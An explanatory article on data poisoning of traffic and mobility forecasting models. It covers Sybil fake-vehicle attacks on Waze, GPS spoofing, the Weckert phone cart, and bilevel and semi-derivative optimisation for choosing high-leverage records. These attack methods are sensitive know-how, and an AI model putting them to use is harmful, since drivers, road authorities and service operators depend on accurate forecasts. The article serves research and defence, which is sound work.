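# Data poisoning of traffic and mobility forecasting models

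## What do traffic forecasting models learn from, and what does it mean to poison them?

A traffic forecasting model predicts how fast traffic will move, or how crowded or busy a road, station or district will be, minutes or hours ahead. Navigation services use these forecasts to pick routes and estimate arrival times, road authorities use them to manage congestion, and taxi and ride-hailing companies use them to send vehicles where customers are likely to be. The model learns from past traffic records, many of which come from outside the organisation that trains it. Anyone who can falsify some of these records may be able to change its predictions. Data poisoning means adding, altering or deleting training records so that a model trained on them predicts what an attacker wants.

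### Where the records come from

Probe data are positions and speeds that phones or vehicles report as they move. The National Academies' *Vehicle Probe Data Primer* (2025) lists sources including mobile phones, fleet vehicles with GPS units, connected cars and apps that track their users' location. Private vendors collect and anonymise the reports, then sell speeds and travel times for each road segment, minute by minute. Each vendor processes the data in its own way, and the transport agencies that buy the product cannot inspect how. Vendors may also change their sources without telling the agencies, which can miss a shift in quality unless they run their own checks.

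The Federal Highway Administration's *The National Performance Management Research Data Set (NPMRDS)* (2020) describes how scattered reports become a regular series. Data providers use the time and location of each probe vehicle to calculate speeds and travel times, then average them for each directional road segment over intervals as short as five minutes. The data set covers more than 400,000 segments, which are about half a mile to a mile long in towns and up to ten miles long in the country. If no probe vehicle crosses a segment during an interval, the entry stays blank. According to *Computing Performance Measures with National Performance Management Research Data Set*, the agency specified no smoothing, outlier removal or filling of gaps with estimates, which distinguishes the data set from commercial feeds and means that strange values reach the user unchanged.

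Fixed sensors measure traffic at one spot on the road. The most common is the loop detector, a coil of wire under the road surface that registers each vehicle passing over it. Loops can count all the traffic in a lane. Probe data cannot, because only some vehicles report, so the vehicle volumes that probe vendors sell are modelled estimates. California has one of the largest detector networks. Caltrans' *Performance Measurement System (PeMS) Data Source*, a page from the state's transport department, describes nearly 40,000 detectors reporting in real time and an archive of more than ten years that anyone can use after registering for free. PeMS has been running since 1999, and the *PeMS 9.0 Final Report* counted 55 registered resellers of its data, so a wrong reading from one detector can spread well beyond PeMS. Caltrans can also revise the archive, as it did when it reprocessed the historical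 data with new algorithms for computing speed.

Each operator record describes a single trip or ticket, such as a taxi ride with its start, end and fare, or the use of a passenger's card at a station gate. To turn these records into a time series, an analyst counts events per zone and interval. In New York, for example, taxi companies submit trip records, and the city adds them up into the monthly counts in NYC OpenData's *Pickups and Drop-offs by Taxi Zone and Industry*. A forecasting model used to dispatch vehicles needs hourly or finer counts, but the procedure is the same. The regulator, the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission, receives the records but does not create them, and it warns in its *Trip Record User Guide* that it "cannot guarantee their accuracy".

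Whatever the source, the trainer ends up with a table that has one row per time step and one column, called a channel, per road segment, sensor or zone. Because the table is produced by averaging and counting, a false report from one phone is combined with every honest report for the same segment and interval, and on a busy road it may barely change the result. An attacker who can write to the finished table avoids this dilution.

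### How a forecaster learns from them

Training starts by cutting the table into windows. A window pairs a history of L consecutive time steps with the H steps that followed, and the model has to produce those H steps from the history. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, a paper on defending forecasters, write the task in its usual form: choose the model's parameters θ so as to minimise

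(1/n) Σ ℓ( f_θ(history), what followed )

where n is the number of windows, f_θ is the forecaster and ℓ is a penalty that grows with the gap between forecast and outcome.

No human labels the examples, because the later part of the series serves as the correct answer for the earlier part. Anyone who alters the series can therefore alter both the inputs and the answers. The windows also overlap, since each starts one step after the previous one. Obioma and colleagues point out that a modified stretch of k steps enters L + H + k − 1 windows. With L and H both at 12, one altered reading appears in 24 windows, 12 times in the history and 12 times in the answer.

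Researchers usually score the trained model by its mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between the forecast and the true value, in the units of the forecast. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each gap by the true value before averaging. A forecast of 12 minutes for a trip that takes 10 is off by 2 minutes, or 20%. MAPE becomes erratic when true values approach zero, as vehicle counts do on quiet roads at night.

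Much of the research uses the same few public datasets, which other researchers extracted from the Californian archive. PEMS03, PEMS04 and PEMS08 contain traffic flow from 358, 307 and 170 channels. Obioma and colleagues train on the first 60% of each series, validate on the next 20% and test on the last 20%. The models use 12 five-minute steps of history to forecast the next 12, so they predict the next hour from the last one.

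Two kinds of neural network recur in this literature. A graph-based forecaster treats the road network as connected points and uses the readings at each point to help forecast traffic at its neighbours. DeepMind (2020), the AI company owned by Google's parent, described one that predicts arrival times for Google Maps. A transformer forecaster learns which past moments, or which other channels, to weight most heavily in each forecast. Five of the six models that Obioma and colleagues attack and defend are transformers.

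A deployed model also needs new data, because traffic changes. Lau (2020) explained in *Google Maps 101* that Google had adjusted its models during the pandemic to favour patterns from the last two to four weeks over anything older. With a shorter history, an attacker's false records make up a larger share of the data but stay in it for less time. If all days count equally, one day of false records makes up about 7% of a two-week history and 0.3% of a year's, but it drops out of the two-week history within a fortnight.

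### Poisoning is different from falsifying the live input

A forecasting model takes in data when it is trained and again each time it makes a forecast. Poisoning puts false records into the training data, which changes the model itself. False records supplied at forecasting time give it a false picture of current traffic but don't change the model, and this is called test-time perturbation. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, reserving "poisoning" for the training stage and using "evasion" for the manipulation of inputs to a deployed model.

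Transport researchers often do not make this distinction. In their survey, *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Wang, Wang and Ban apply "data poisoning" to both stages, which they admit is "a little abuse of the terminology", and find that most of the attacks they review take place at the live stage. Yu, Thorpe and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing Resource Allocation Against Data-Poisoning Attacks in Traffic Routing*, also use the term for falsified data that misdirect traffic flows. They propose placing sensors on selected road links so that an operator can tell which kind of attack is under way and route traffic accordingly.

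Using "poisoning" this broadly is likely to make readers overcount the attacks on the training of traffic forecasters. The survey cites the same two studies of attacks on traffic prediction, published in 2022 and 2023, first as examples of live-stage manipulation and later as examples of corrupting the predictor through its training data. From here on, "poisoning" refers only to attacks on training data.

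A test-time perturbation stops affecting forecasts when the false input stops, but a poisoned model keeps giving bad forecasts until somebody retrains it on clean data. The two attacks also affect different forecasts. According to Google's *Data foundation*, which describes the inputs to one of its road-traffic products, predictions for short routes depend largely on current data, while predictions for the distant parts of long routes and for roads with few live signals rely more on historical patterns. Corrupted historical data would therefore probably do the most damage to forecasts for long trips and quiet roads.

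The same false record can be both a live input and training data. Google builds its historical traffic patterns over time from the same user data that it uses for live speeds. A phone that reports a false speed this afternoon may distort this afternoon's forecast without changing the model. If that report is archived and included in the next round of training, it becomes poisoned training data.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

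Researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and means. Checking all three helps when comparing results, since an attack may look devastating only because it assumes an attacker with extensive knowledge or access.

An attacker who wants general error tries to make the forecasts as wrong as possible, in any direction. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an attack on availability, because users can no longer rely on the service. A more selective attacker wants a chosen bias, such as making a particular road always look slow at five o'clock. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expresses both goals in one mathematical framework. Let x̄ be the honest data, x the poisoned data, and S(x) the model that results from training on x. For general error, the attacker makes the distance |S(x) − S(x̄)| as large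 as possible. For a chosen bias, the attacker picks a desired model y* and makes |S(x) − y*| as small as possible. In both cases, a limit on the total change, ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ δ, keeps the tampering hard to notice. The calculation is nested because the attacker must work out how each change to the data would affect the trained model. The paper tests its method on a model that detects lane changes, so its framework can be used to describe attacks on traffic forecasts, but its results don't measure how much those attacks would degrade them.

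A model can keep a good average score even if an attacker biases selected forecasts. If poisoning adds 30 vehicles to the average error on one sensor in PEMS04 and leaves the other 306 unchanged, the MAE over the whole network rises by less than 0.1 vehicles, which an engineer would take for noise.

A model poisoned with a backdoor forecasts normally until its input contains a pattern the attacker chose in advance, and only then produces a false forecast. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the live input, which makes them harder to carry out than a plain bias.

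Researchers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and its training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them, and may only be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its parameters. Attackers who cannot see the model often train a substitute on similar data, design the attack against it, and hope the attack also works on the real model. The survey by Wang and colleagues found that most attacks on transport systems assume full knowledge. That is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but it provides little evidence of what an outsider could do. Outsiders may still have access to useful data, since anyone with a PeMS account can download the kind of data a Californian forecaster might train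 on, even if the model itself is secret. Obioma and colleagues assume roughly this sort of attacker, who knows the clean series and can train a model from the same family but cannot interfere with the victim's training.

How an attacker can poison the data depends on where they can reach it, from a single phone to a company's database. Anyone whose reports the service accepts can add records, including someone who runs many fake phones in software. Altering records requires access to a real device, the connection or the stored data. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as inserting or modifying training data. For traffic data, deletion should count too, because so many of the values are averages. Removing the slow trips from an interval raises its average speed, even though every remaining record is genuine. Their NIST taxonomy also distinguishes attacks by whether the attacker controls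 the labels of the training examples. That distinction matters much less in traffic forecasting, where the labels are later readings from the same series.

A simple forecaster might predict the travel time on a road from past trips at the same hour. If ten genuine records all give 10 minutes and an attacker adds a false one of 20, a forecast based on the mean rises to 120/11, or about 10.9 minutes, which is 9% too high if the next trip also takes 10 minutes. The median stays at 10. The same difference appears in larger models, because training with squared error pulls a forecast towards the mean of the outcomes that followed similar histories, while training with absolute error pulls it towards their median. But the median resists false records only while genuine ones are in the majority. If two vehicles crossed a rural segment in 10 minutes each, three false reports of 20 minutes are enough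 to make the median 20.

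## How do false records get into the training data?

Navigation services accept positions and speeds from any device that runs their app, but they cannot verify that there is a car on the road. This probe data is therefore the easiest kind of traffic data for an outsider to falsify. Sensor readings and operators' trip records are harder to access, but someone with access may need to change very little to poison a model.

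*Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2020) classifies attackers on navigation services by the equipment they would use. The researchers based the ratings below on judgement, not measurement.

| How the false reports arise | Skill needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real phones carried to the target road | Low | High |
| The attacker's own phones, fed false satellite signals | Moderate | Very high |
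| Bystanders' phones, fed false satellite signals | Moderate | Moderate |
| Phones emulated in software | High | Moderate |
| Other people's devices, taken over with malware | Very high | Moderate to high |
| Many phones used to report invented incidents | Low | High |

Researchers have tested software-emulated phones more thoroughly than any other method in the table, and found that they cost less than the ratings suggest.

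### Fake vehicles run in software

A Sybil device is a fake phone or vehicle that exists only in software, and one person usually controls many of them. In 2014 a group at the Technion, a university in Haifa, used 15 to create a fake traffic jam on Waze, a navigation app that then had about 50 million users. *Exploiting Social Navigation*, by Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, describes how the group ran ordinary copies of the app on emulated phones and fed them invented positions on the campus roads. Waze asked new users for an email address but did not check that it worked. The app displayed a jam moving at 8 km/h and changed its suggested route from a 1.5 km trip taking 3 minutes to a 1.6 km trip taking 4 minutes. The jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the fake cars stopped. The experiment ran on free software and a single 16-core machine.

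In earlier attempts, fake cars that stood still produced no jam, and neither did large groups that gradually slowed down. Waze showed congestion only after the fake cars had driven the same road fast. The researchers concluded that Waze was comparing current speeds with earlier ones, so slow traffic on a campus looked normal until faster traffic had been recorded there. They had also staggered the cars' start times and varied their movements to make them look human, but the jam still appeared without these disguises.

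A second group tested Waze on many more roads. In *Ghost Riders*, a 2018 paper that extends their 2016 work, Wang, Wang and colleagues (not the Wang and colleagues who surveyed attacks on transport systems) found that one slow virtual vehicle could create a jam on Waze if no real user was nearby. This held on three rural roads in Texas and on 18 more in five other US states and British Columbia. The group chose nearly empty roads, worked mostly in the small hours, kept scanning for real users and stopped two tests when somebody came close.

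Emulating phones takes so much computing power that a laptop could run only ten at a time. After working out how the app communicated with Waze's server, the researchers replaced the emulators with small scripts and ran 1,000 virtual vehicles on one modest server, using 2% of its processor. They simulated all 1,000 driving slowly along a secluded Texas highway for an hour. Waze showed a traffic jam within five minutes and kept showing it until the test ended, although every report came from the same IP address.

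Waze also rerouted a test user once the false jam made the original route slower than a detour. Wang and colleagues believe they affected no real drivers. Their experiments therefore show that false reports changed Waze's advice, but not how many people followed it.

Fake devices can also make a place look busy. Eryonucu and Papadimitratos published a paper on Sybil attacks against Google Maps in 2022. In a later paper, *Detecting Mobile Crowdsensing Sybil Attackers via Presence Verification* (2024), they cite it as an example of emulated devices inflating a place's popularity. This could affect models that forecast crowding at stations or demand for taxis in a district, even if those models don't use road speeds.

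### How many fake vehicles does it take?

On roads with real users, the fake vehicles have to compete with honest reports. To see how Waze resolved the conflict, Wang and colleagues sent a slow group and a fast group of virtual vehicles past the same point together and recorded the speed on the map. Waze did not take a simple average. A formula that gave extra weight to the larger group predicted the displayed speed accurately:

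displayed speed = (S_major × n_major + S_mean × n_minor) / (n_major + n_minor)

Here n_major and n_minor are the numbers of vehicles in the larger and smaller groups, S_major is the speed of the larger group, and S_mean is the ordinary average of all vehicle speeds. Suppose one fake vehicle reports 10 mph and three real ones report 30 mph. The ordinary average is 25 mph, but the formula gives 28.75. With three fake vehicles and one real one, the ordinary average is 15 mph and the formula gives 11.25. Compared with an ordinary average, the formula reduces the influence of fake vehicles when they are in the minority but increases it when they are in the majority. Waze may have changed the formula since.

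A simulation study reached a similar conclusion about local majorities. In *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025) simulated a navigation service on a model of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles over 24 hours. Half the vehicles used the service, which estimated the speed on each road from reports sent in the previous five minutes. On three roads with no genuine users, one fake vehicle was enough to divert a driver. On stretches with genuine users, the attacker needed 4, 6 or 12 fake vehicles.

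The researchers then ran 54 larger attacks, which used between 14 and 825 fake vehicles each. On average, the fakes made up about 3% of all the service's users during an attack, but 76% of the users who travelled along the targeted roads. An attacker therefore needs to dominate only the targeted road, not the whole city. Doing so is easy at night or in the countryside, but much harder on a main road at rush hour.

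Once a false traffic jam leads drivers to avoid a road, they stop sending honest reports from it. Söderhäll and colleagues point out that the attacker can then sustain the jam with fewer fake vehicles. The service then has only a few reports to store for that road and hour, most of them false.

### How Waze responded

Wang and colleagues tried to alert Google, which owns Waze, before they first wrote up their results in November 2014. By October 2015 the app sent positions only while the user was driving, which cut the location data it sent by a factor of nearly ten. Waze responded publicly the day after press coverage in April 2016 and released a series of updates. One update encoded the app's messages to the server, but the researchers deciphered the new format within a day. Waze began working with them in May 2016 and introduced verification by text message, which the researchers also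 got around.

Most of these changes addressed another finding from the same research, that fake devices could follow individual Waze users around a city. Sending less location data and removing permanent identifiers made such tracking harder but did little to stop false congestion. Text-message verification makes each fake account more expensive, but a verified account can still report a car that isn't there. The researchers themselves proposed having nearby phones confirm each other's presence, which is a form of provenance check.

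Söderhäll and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no commercial service had yet introduced measures to prevent or detect Sybil devices. Waze's verification is at least a partial counterexample, and companies have good reasons not to publicise their filters. The published attacks on Waze are good evidence that the weakness existed, but they are about a decade old and so a poor guide to how many fake vehicles an attacker would need today.

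### Real phones that are not in cars

In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones through the streets of Berlin, including the one outside Google's office, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. *Google Maps Hacks* (Ahlert, 2020), the text published with the work, says it turned a green street red and sent cars along other routes, but nobody seems to have counted how many cars changed route.

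9to5Google's *Google Maps 'hack' uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* at first warned that the stunt might be fake, then added a reply from Google that treated it as real. A spokesperson said the company could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but had not "quite cracked traveling by wagon". Weckert later said that each phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation. The cart had to keep moving, often up and down the same street several times, and the jam disappeared when a vehicle using Google Maps drove past at normal speed.

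That last detail makes the attack look weaker than the famous picture of the cart suggests, because a single real driver apparently outweighed 99 phones. Google may have given more weight to the newest report, or recognised that the phones were moving together, but it isn't clear from Weckert's account which. The method is also laborious to repeat, since somebody has to obtain the phones and walk them down the road each time. Its advantage for an attacker is that the phones, SIM cards and movement are all genuine, so a check that rejects emulators would accept them.

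### False satellite signals

A phone can also send false reports without its owner's knowledge if it miscalculates its position. Phones find their position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so an attacker can use a nearby transmitter to imitate them at higher power and make the phone calculate a position the attacker has chosen. This is called spoofing. The navigation app then reports the false position as usual, from a real account on a real device.

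Raponi and colleagues describe an attacker who spoofs the phones of a crowd in Rome so that they all appear on one street in Manhattan. The attacker could reach many phones at once at a concert, sports event or airport, and would need only a laptop and an inexpensive programmable radio. Spoofing can also make a congested road look clear, because phones in the jam that calculate a position elsewhere no longer report slow speeds for that road. The effect on the road's archived data is the same as deleting those phones' records.

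The paper reports no trial of either attack. It cites a 2018 study by Zeng and colleagues in which a nearby attacker misled a car's navigation system with false signals, so there is experimental evidence that an individual target can be spoofed. It is less certain that spoofing could alter a traffic map on a large scale. The stationary cars at the Technion and Weckert's stationary cart had no effect, which suggests that making a crowd's phones report one fixed point would not look like a jam either. The attacker would have to make the phones appear to travel slowly along the road, which Raponi and colleagues mention but do not test. Hundreds of phones crossing the Atlantic in a second would also be easy to notice, whereas a shift of a few streets would be less conspicuous.

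Location spoofing may put false records into an archive even when the spoofer isn't trying to corrupt traffic data. A transmitter meant to confuse one vehicle or aircraft can affect any receiver in range, and phones that report the wrong street will lower or raise the speeds recorded there.

### Operators' trips, sensors and databases

Taxi, ride-hailing and bike-sharing companies count trips, so a false trip can change the demand a model learns. Wang and colleagues mention "ghost drivers" on Uber, who faked rides to collect bonuses. The researchers also wrote scripts that could send invented positions to Uber, as they had done with Waze.

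These drivers wanted money, but their fake rides would still distort a demand forecast if the company left them in the data. Suppose a district has 20 genuine pickups between six and seven o'clock and drivers invent another 5. A model trained on the total will overestimate demand by 25%. If a bonus applies at the same hour each week, the fake rides will recur on schedule and look like regular demand. Fraud investigators may identify them weeks later, but that helps the forecaster only if someone also removes them from the training data.

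Loop detectors are fixed sensors that often have a channel to themselves, so no genuine reports dilute a false reading. However, the attacker has to reach the detector, its roadside equipment or the connection that carries its data. Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Digital Eyes on the Road* that street cameras are often more expensive to manipulate at scale than phones because the attacker must interfere with physical infrastructure.

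Someone who can write to the central database avoids that expense and can alter thousands of channels at once. An intruder could do this, but employees and contractors may already have the access they need. Business partners, such as the taxi companies that report their trips to New York, can supply false figures without breaking into anything. An insider can also delete records, which an outsider with fake phones cannot. These risks are inferred from who handles the data, whereas the attacks on Waze were tested in a published experiment.

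Buying data from several suppliers gives less protection than it seems to. Tavori and colleagues warn that comparing feeds works only if they are independent. Two commercial products may both rely on the same phones, and a false report can then appear in both and seem to be confirmed.

### Who would want to do this?

Most of the suggested motives are local and commercial. Raponi and colleagues imagine a shopkeeper who makes the streets around a competitor look congested. Ben Sinai and colleagues suggest that an attacker might keep drivers away from a toll road, or clear a road for their own use. A terrorist could also use false jams to steer a victim onto a known route, and a criminal could use them to delay the police.

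Many of these people would not need to poison a model. A criminal who wants to delay the police for 20 minutes needs a false live map at the right moment, and corrupting next month's forecasts would not help. Poisoning makes more sense for someone who would gain from a lasting bias, like the shopkeeper who wants the competitor's street to look slow every Saturday. It could also appeal to a company whose contract or bonus depends on recorded travel times, although the company may only be after the false record, with the damaged forecast as a side effect.

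Poisoning may well happen most often as a side effect. Drivers who fake rides, artists who pull handcarts full of phones and researchers who test a live service all create false records for their own reasons. If the operator keeps those records, the next model will learn from them even if nobody meant to poison it.

### From the live map to the training archive

The experiments on Waze and Google Maps showed that false reports could change a live map and, on Waze, a suggested route. None of the researchers retrained a forecasting model on the false reports and measured its errors. Söderhäll and colleagues left historical data out of their simulation. Several more things have to happen before a false jam leads to a poisoned forecast.

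First, the operator has to keep the record. The false jams on Waze disappeared from the map within about half an hour, but Waze may still have stored them. Tavori and colleagues write that navigation platforms combine recent reports with historical baselines, and Google draws both from the same user data. This suggests that a report accepted for the live map may also be archived. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company archives the original report, the average speed for the road, or a version that its engineers have cleaned.

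Cleaning the training data could stop many attacks. The operator of a live map has to decide within minutes whether a jam is real, whereas an engineer preparing training data can look at what happened afterwards, compare the road with nearby ones and remove reports from accounts that the company has since banned. But an operator may hide a suspicious jam from drivers and forget to delete the reports behind it, so they could still end up in the training data.

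The false record must then make up enough of the relevant history to affect the forecast. A false jam of one hour fills 12 five-minute entries, about 0.01% of a year's data for that road. The share is much larger if the forecast depends on what usually happens at that hour of the week. Suppose traffic on a road always moves at 60 km/h on Mondays at five o'clock, until one Monday an attacker makes it appear to move at 8 km/h. This lowers the average over the last 52 Mondays to only 59 km/h, but the average over the last four to 47 km/h. An attacker who repeated this every Monday for four weeks would replace the four-week history completely, but would also give the operator four chances to notice.

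The Technion experiment comes closest to showing that false data can change what a service has learned. If the researchers were right that Waze compared current speeds with earlier ones, their fast fake cars changed the baseline for judging the slow ones. But they inferred this rule from outside Waze, and the earlier speeds may have come from only the previous few minutes. A temporary average like that is very different from a model trained on months of data.

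Some false records can also pass from one company to another. When Wang and colleagues reported fake accidents and construction sites on Waze, Google Maps displayed them about two minutes later without verifying them, but it did not display the false congestion they had created on Waze. Anyone who trains a model on bought or borrowed data therefore needs to know which kinds of record the supplier passes on and what checks it made first.

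Removing every fake report might not remove all of an attack's effects from the training data. If a false jam sends enough drivers down a side street, that street may become congested, and the drivers' phones will accurately report traffic that would not have existed without the attack. In one simulated attack in Ingolstadt, a single road received 110 extra users.

### Faults that look like attacks

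Odd traffic data often has an innocent explanation. Weckert got his idea after noticing that Google Maps reacted to crowds at a demonstration in Berlin and at the protests in Hong Kong. The phones were real and were moving slowly, but their owners were on foot. Such reports distort a forecast of vehicle speeds but are valid data for a forecast of crowding, so an operator who deletes them as an attack on the speed model may make the crowding model less accurate.

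Software faults can be harder to recognise from outside. In October 2026, *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) described reports of crashes and other hazards that stayed on the map for hours or days. Google Maps normally removes a report if nobody confirms it. Users complained about Chicago in particular, and McNeal also noticed many old reports around Indianapolis, Minneapolis and Iowa City. McNeal attributed them to a glitch, probably on Google's servers. A group of Sybil devices could have a similar effect, since Wang and colleagues had found that fake accounts could keep an invented incident on Waze by repeatedly endorsing it.

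Such a glitch could affect only speed forecasters that use incident reports. If the old reports entered such a model's training data, hundreds of supposed crashes would appear on roads where traffic was flowing normally, and the model might then underestimate the delay from a real crash.

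## How can a few altered records bias a model's predictions?

A false record affects some forecasts more than others. Its effect depends on where it lies among the other records, so an attacker who can see them all can pick the few with the most influence. A model simple enough to fit by hand illustrates why.

### Why some records count for more than others

Suppose traffic on a road beside a stadium slows after a match, and a model forecasts the delay from the minutes since the final whistle. The records, written as (minutes since the whistle, delay in minutes), are (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4). Least squares, the most common way to fit a line, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps to the points. Here that line has a slope of 1 and passes through every point, so the model forecasts a 5-minute delay at minute 5.

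If an attacker adds 2 minutes to the last delay, the slope rises to 1.4 and the forecast rises from 5 to 6.6 minutes. If the attacker adds them to the middle delay instead, the slope stays at 1, but the whole line moves up by 0.4 minutes and the forecast rises to 5.4. The same error therefore changes the forecast four times as much in the last delay as in the middle one.

Statisticians call this difference leverage. A least-squares line always passes through the average of the points, which here lies at minute 2, and a record far from that average can turn the line as a long handle turns a bolt. For a straight line, the leverage of record i is

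h_i = 1/n + (t_i − m)² / Σ(t_j − m)²

where n is the number of records, t_i is the minute of record i and m is the average minute. Leverage measures how far the fitted line follows a record when its value changes. It is 0.6 for the last record and 0.2 for the middle one. High leverage also makes a false record less conspicuous. After the attacker raises the last delay to 6, the line passes 0.8 below it. After the same change to the middle delay, the line passes 1.6 below. The more harmful record therefore lies closer to the line, which is awkward for a filter that looks for large gaps.

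The effect on a particular forecast also has a direction:

| Minute of the record | Change in the forecast for minute 5 if its delay rises by 1 minute |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | +0.5 |
| 4 | +0.8 |

An attacker who could change every delay by 2 minutes would lower the first two and raise the other three, pushing the forecast from 5 minutes to 9. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel out and, on average, leave the forecast at 5.

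More data weaken the attack. If the archive held the same five readings from each of 100 matches, adding 2 minutes to one of the last readings would raise the forecast by only about one second. But the attacker could regain leverage by adding a record far from the rest. A single false record at minute 40, added to those 500, would have a leverage of 0.59, almost as much as the last of the original five. Such a record would be easy to spot, so an attacker has to balance influence against the risk of discovery.

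### The attacker's problem has two levels

With five records and a straight line, anyone can work out the best lie from the table. For a larger model the attacker needs a systematic search, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction*, set out as one optimisation inside another. They belong to the group that surveyed attacks on transport systems. In the notation of their later paper, the problem is:

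Outer level: choose x to maximise |S(x) − S(x̄)|, subject to ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ δ and x ∈ X

Inner level: S(x) is the y that minimises g₀(x, y), subject to gᵢ(x, y) ≤ 0 or gᵢ(x, y) = 0 for each limit i

The inner level is ordinary training. The data are x, the model's parameters are y, and g₀ is the training penalty. In the stadium example, y consists of the line's slope and height, and g₀ is the sum of squared gaps. The functions gᵢ express limits on the model, such as a maximum plausible slope.

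The outer level is the attack, which moves the model as far as possible from the one trained on the honest data x̄ without changing the data by more than δ. X contains the data sets that obey any other rules, such as that a car cannot overtake the one in front on a single-lane road. In model-targeted poisoning, the attacker instead chooses a model y* that would serve their purpose, then looks for data that produce it by minimising |S(x) − y*|.

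S(x) is rarely available as a formula, so the attacker has to retrain the model, or estimate the result of retraining, to know what a change to the data would do.

### Why ordinary gradients fail

The usual estimate relies on a gradient, which gives the rate at which the attacker's goal changes as each data value changes. If the model has no limits, the training penalty is flat at the best fit, so its derivative with respect to y is zero. The best fit must stay at such a flat spot as the data change, which gives the rate at which the model moves:

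dS/dx = −[∂²g₀/∂y²]⁻¹ ∂²g₀/∂y∂x

The attacker multiplies this by the rate at which the goal changes with the model, then shifts the data in the most useful direction.

Transport models often have limits because engineers know that queues take time to clear and green lights last a limited time. Suppose the stadium model's slope cannot exceed 1.4. The attacker adds 2 minutes to the last delay, and the slope reaches that limit. Adding another minute now raises the forecast by 0.2, because the line can move up but cannot get steeper. Removing a minute lowers the forecast by 0.8, because the line can become less steep. The forecast therefore has no single gradient at that point, since it changes at a different rate in each direction.

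An attacker who ignores the limit can even weaken the attack. Before the slope reaches 1.4, lowering the first delay by a minute raises the forecast by 0.4. Once the slope is stuck at 1.4, the same change lowers the whole line, reducing the forecast by 0.2.

Wang and colleagues (2025) give an even simpler case. A single data value x starts at 0, and the attacker can move it anywhere between −1 and 1. The model picks the smallest y that is at least x and at least −x, which is |x|. The attacker wants to maximise x + 2y, or x + 2|x|. The gradient of |x| does not exist at 0, where the graph has a corner, but the attacker can still compare the two directions. Moving right from 0 raises the objective at a rate of 3, and moving left raises it at a rate of 1. The attacker should therefore move right, reaching 3 at x = 1, compared with 1 at x = −1.

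These one-sided rates are called semi-derivatives. To compute them for a real model, Wang and colleagues replace the training penalty near the current fit with a quadratic approximation and the limits with linear approximations. Solving this smaller problem shows how the model would respond to a change in a given direction, including whether it would stay at a limit or move away from it. The attack repeatedly finds the record with the most influence, shifts it slightly in the best direction, and refits the model.

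The method requires that the limits in force be independent of each other and that the penalty curve upwards around the solution. A small change in the data then changes the model by at most K times as much, for some finite K. This property, called Lipschitz continuity, rules out sudden jumps, but K can still be huge. In an artificial example with ten points and a setting that made K larger than 20,000, moving one point by 1 changed the slope from 1,960 to −206. Nobody would use that setting in practice, but it shows that a small change in the data can have a large effect even when K is finite.

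### A false queue at a traffic light

In their first experiment, Wang and colleagues attack a model that estimates the length of a queue at a traffic light. They use real records in which vehicles reported when they reached a point before the junction and how long they took to get through. Within one cycle of the lights, vehicles that arrive later usually wait less, because the queue is already clearing. The model fits a downward-sloping line to the delays, and the point where the line reaches zero indicates the end of the queue.

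A modest change in the line's slope can substantially move the point where it reaches zero. If the line starts at a delay of 40 seconds and falls by 1 second for each second of later arrival, it reaches zero after 40 seconds. If it falls by only 0.8 seconds, it reaches zero after 50 seconds, and the estimated queue is 25% longer.

The attack could make only small changes, and it had to keep vehicles in order with a minimum gap between them and the slope within a physically plausible range. As leverage predicts, vehicles at the head and tail of the queue had the most influence. The attack lowered the delays near the head and raised those near the tail, which flattened the line and made the queue look longer. Random noise had little effect.

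A gradient attack that targeted the most influential vehicle did about as much damage as the semi-derivative attack until the 13th step, when the slope reached its limit. The gradient attack continued in the old directions, and by about the 17th step it was undoing some of its own damage. The semi-derivative attack switched to raising delays, which moved the line sideways without changing its slope. This was slower, but the error in the queue estimate kept growing. The semi-derivative attack also did better in tests on NGSIM, a public set of vehicle trajectories from the US Department of Transportation.

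The researchers simulated a junction whose signals responded to estimated queues, and attacked the estimates for the west–east approach to see how wrong estimates would affect traffic. Total delay rose by 8% on average at medium demand and by 15% at high demand. It did not change at low demand, because no queue formed.

The damage in these figures depends on traffic conditions, and a small statistical bias can affect people waiting at the lights. But the figures come from one simulated junction, and they are little guide to the lasting harm that poisoning can do, because the model refits its line from fresh reports in each signal cycle. The false reports are both its training data and its live input, so when they stop, the next cycle's estimate can be correct again. A forecaster trained on months of records would keep the bias for longer, but a handful of vehicles would make up a far smaller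 part of its data.

Standard outlier filters did not correct the queue estimates. However, *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods* (Wang, 2023) found that trusted roadside data could help defend the estimates.

### Steering a model towards chosen weights

The second experiment is a model-targeted attack on a support vector machine, which separates two classes of records by drawing a boundary with as wide a margin as possible on either side. The model used GPS data to tell cars from trucks by how much their acceleration and deceleration varied. Trained on clean data, it gave these two features weights of −11.2 and −2.5, so it relied mostly on acceleration. The attacker wanted the two weights to be equal.

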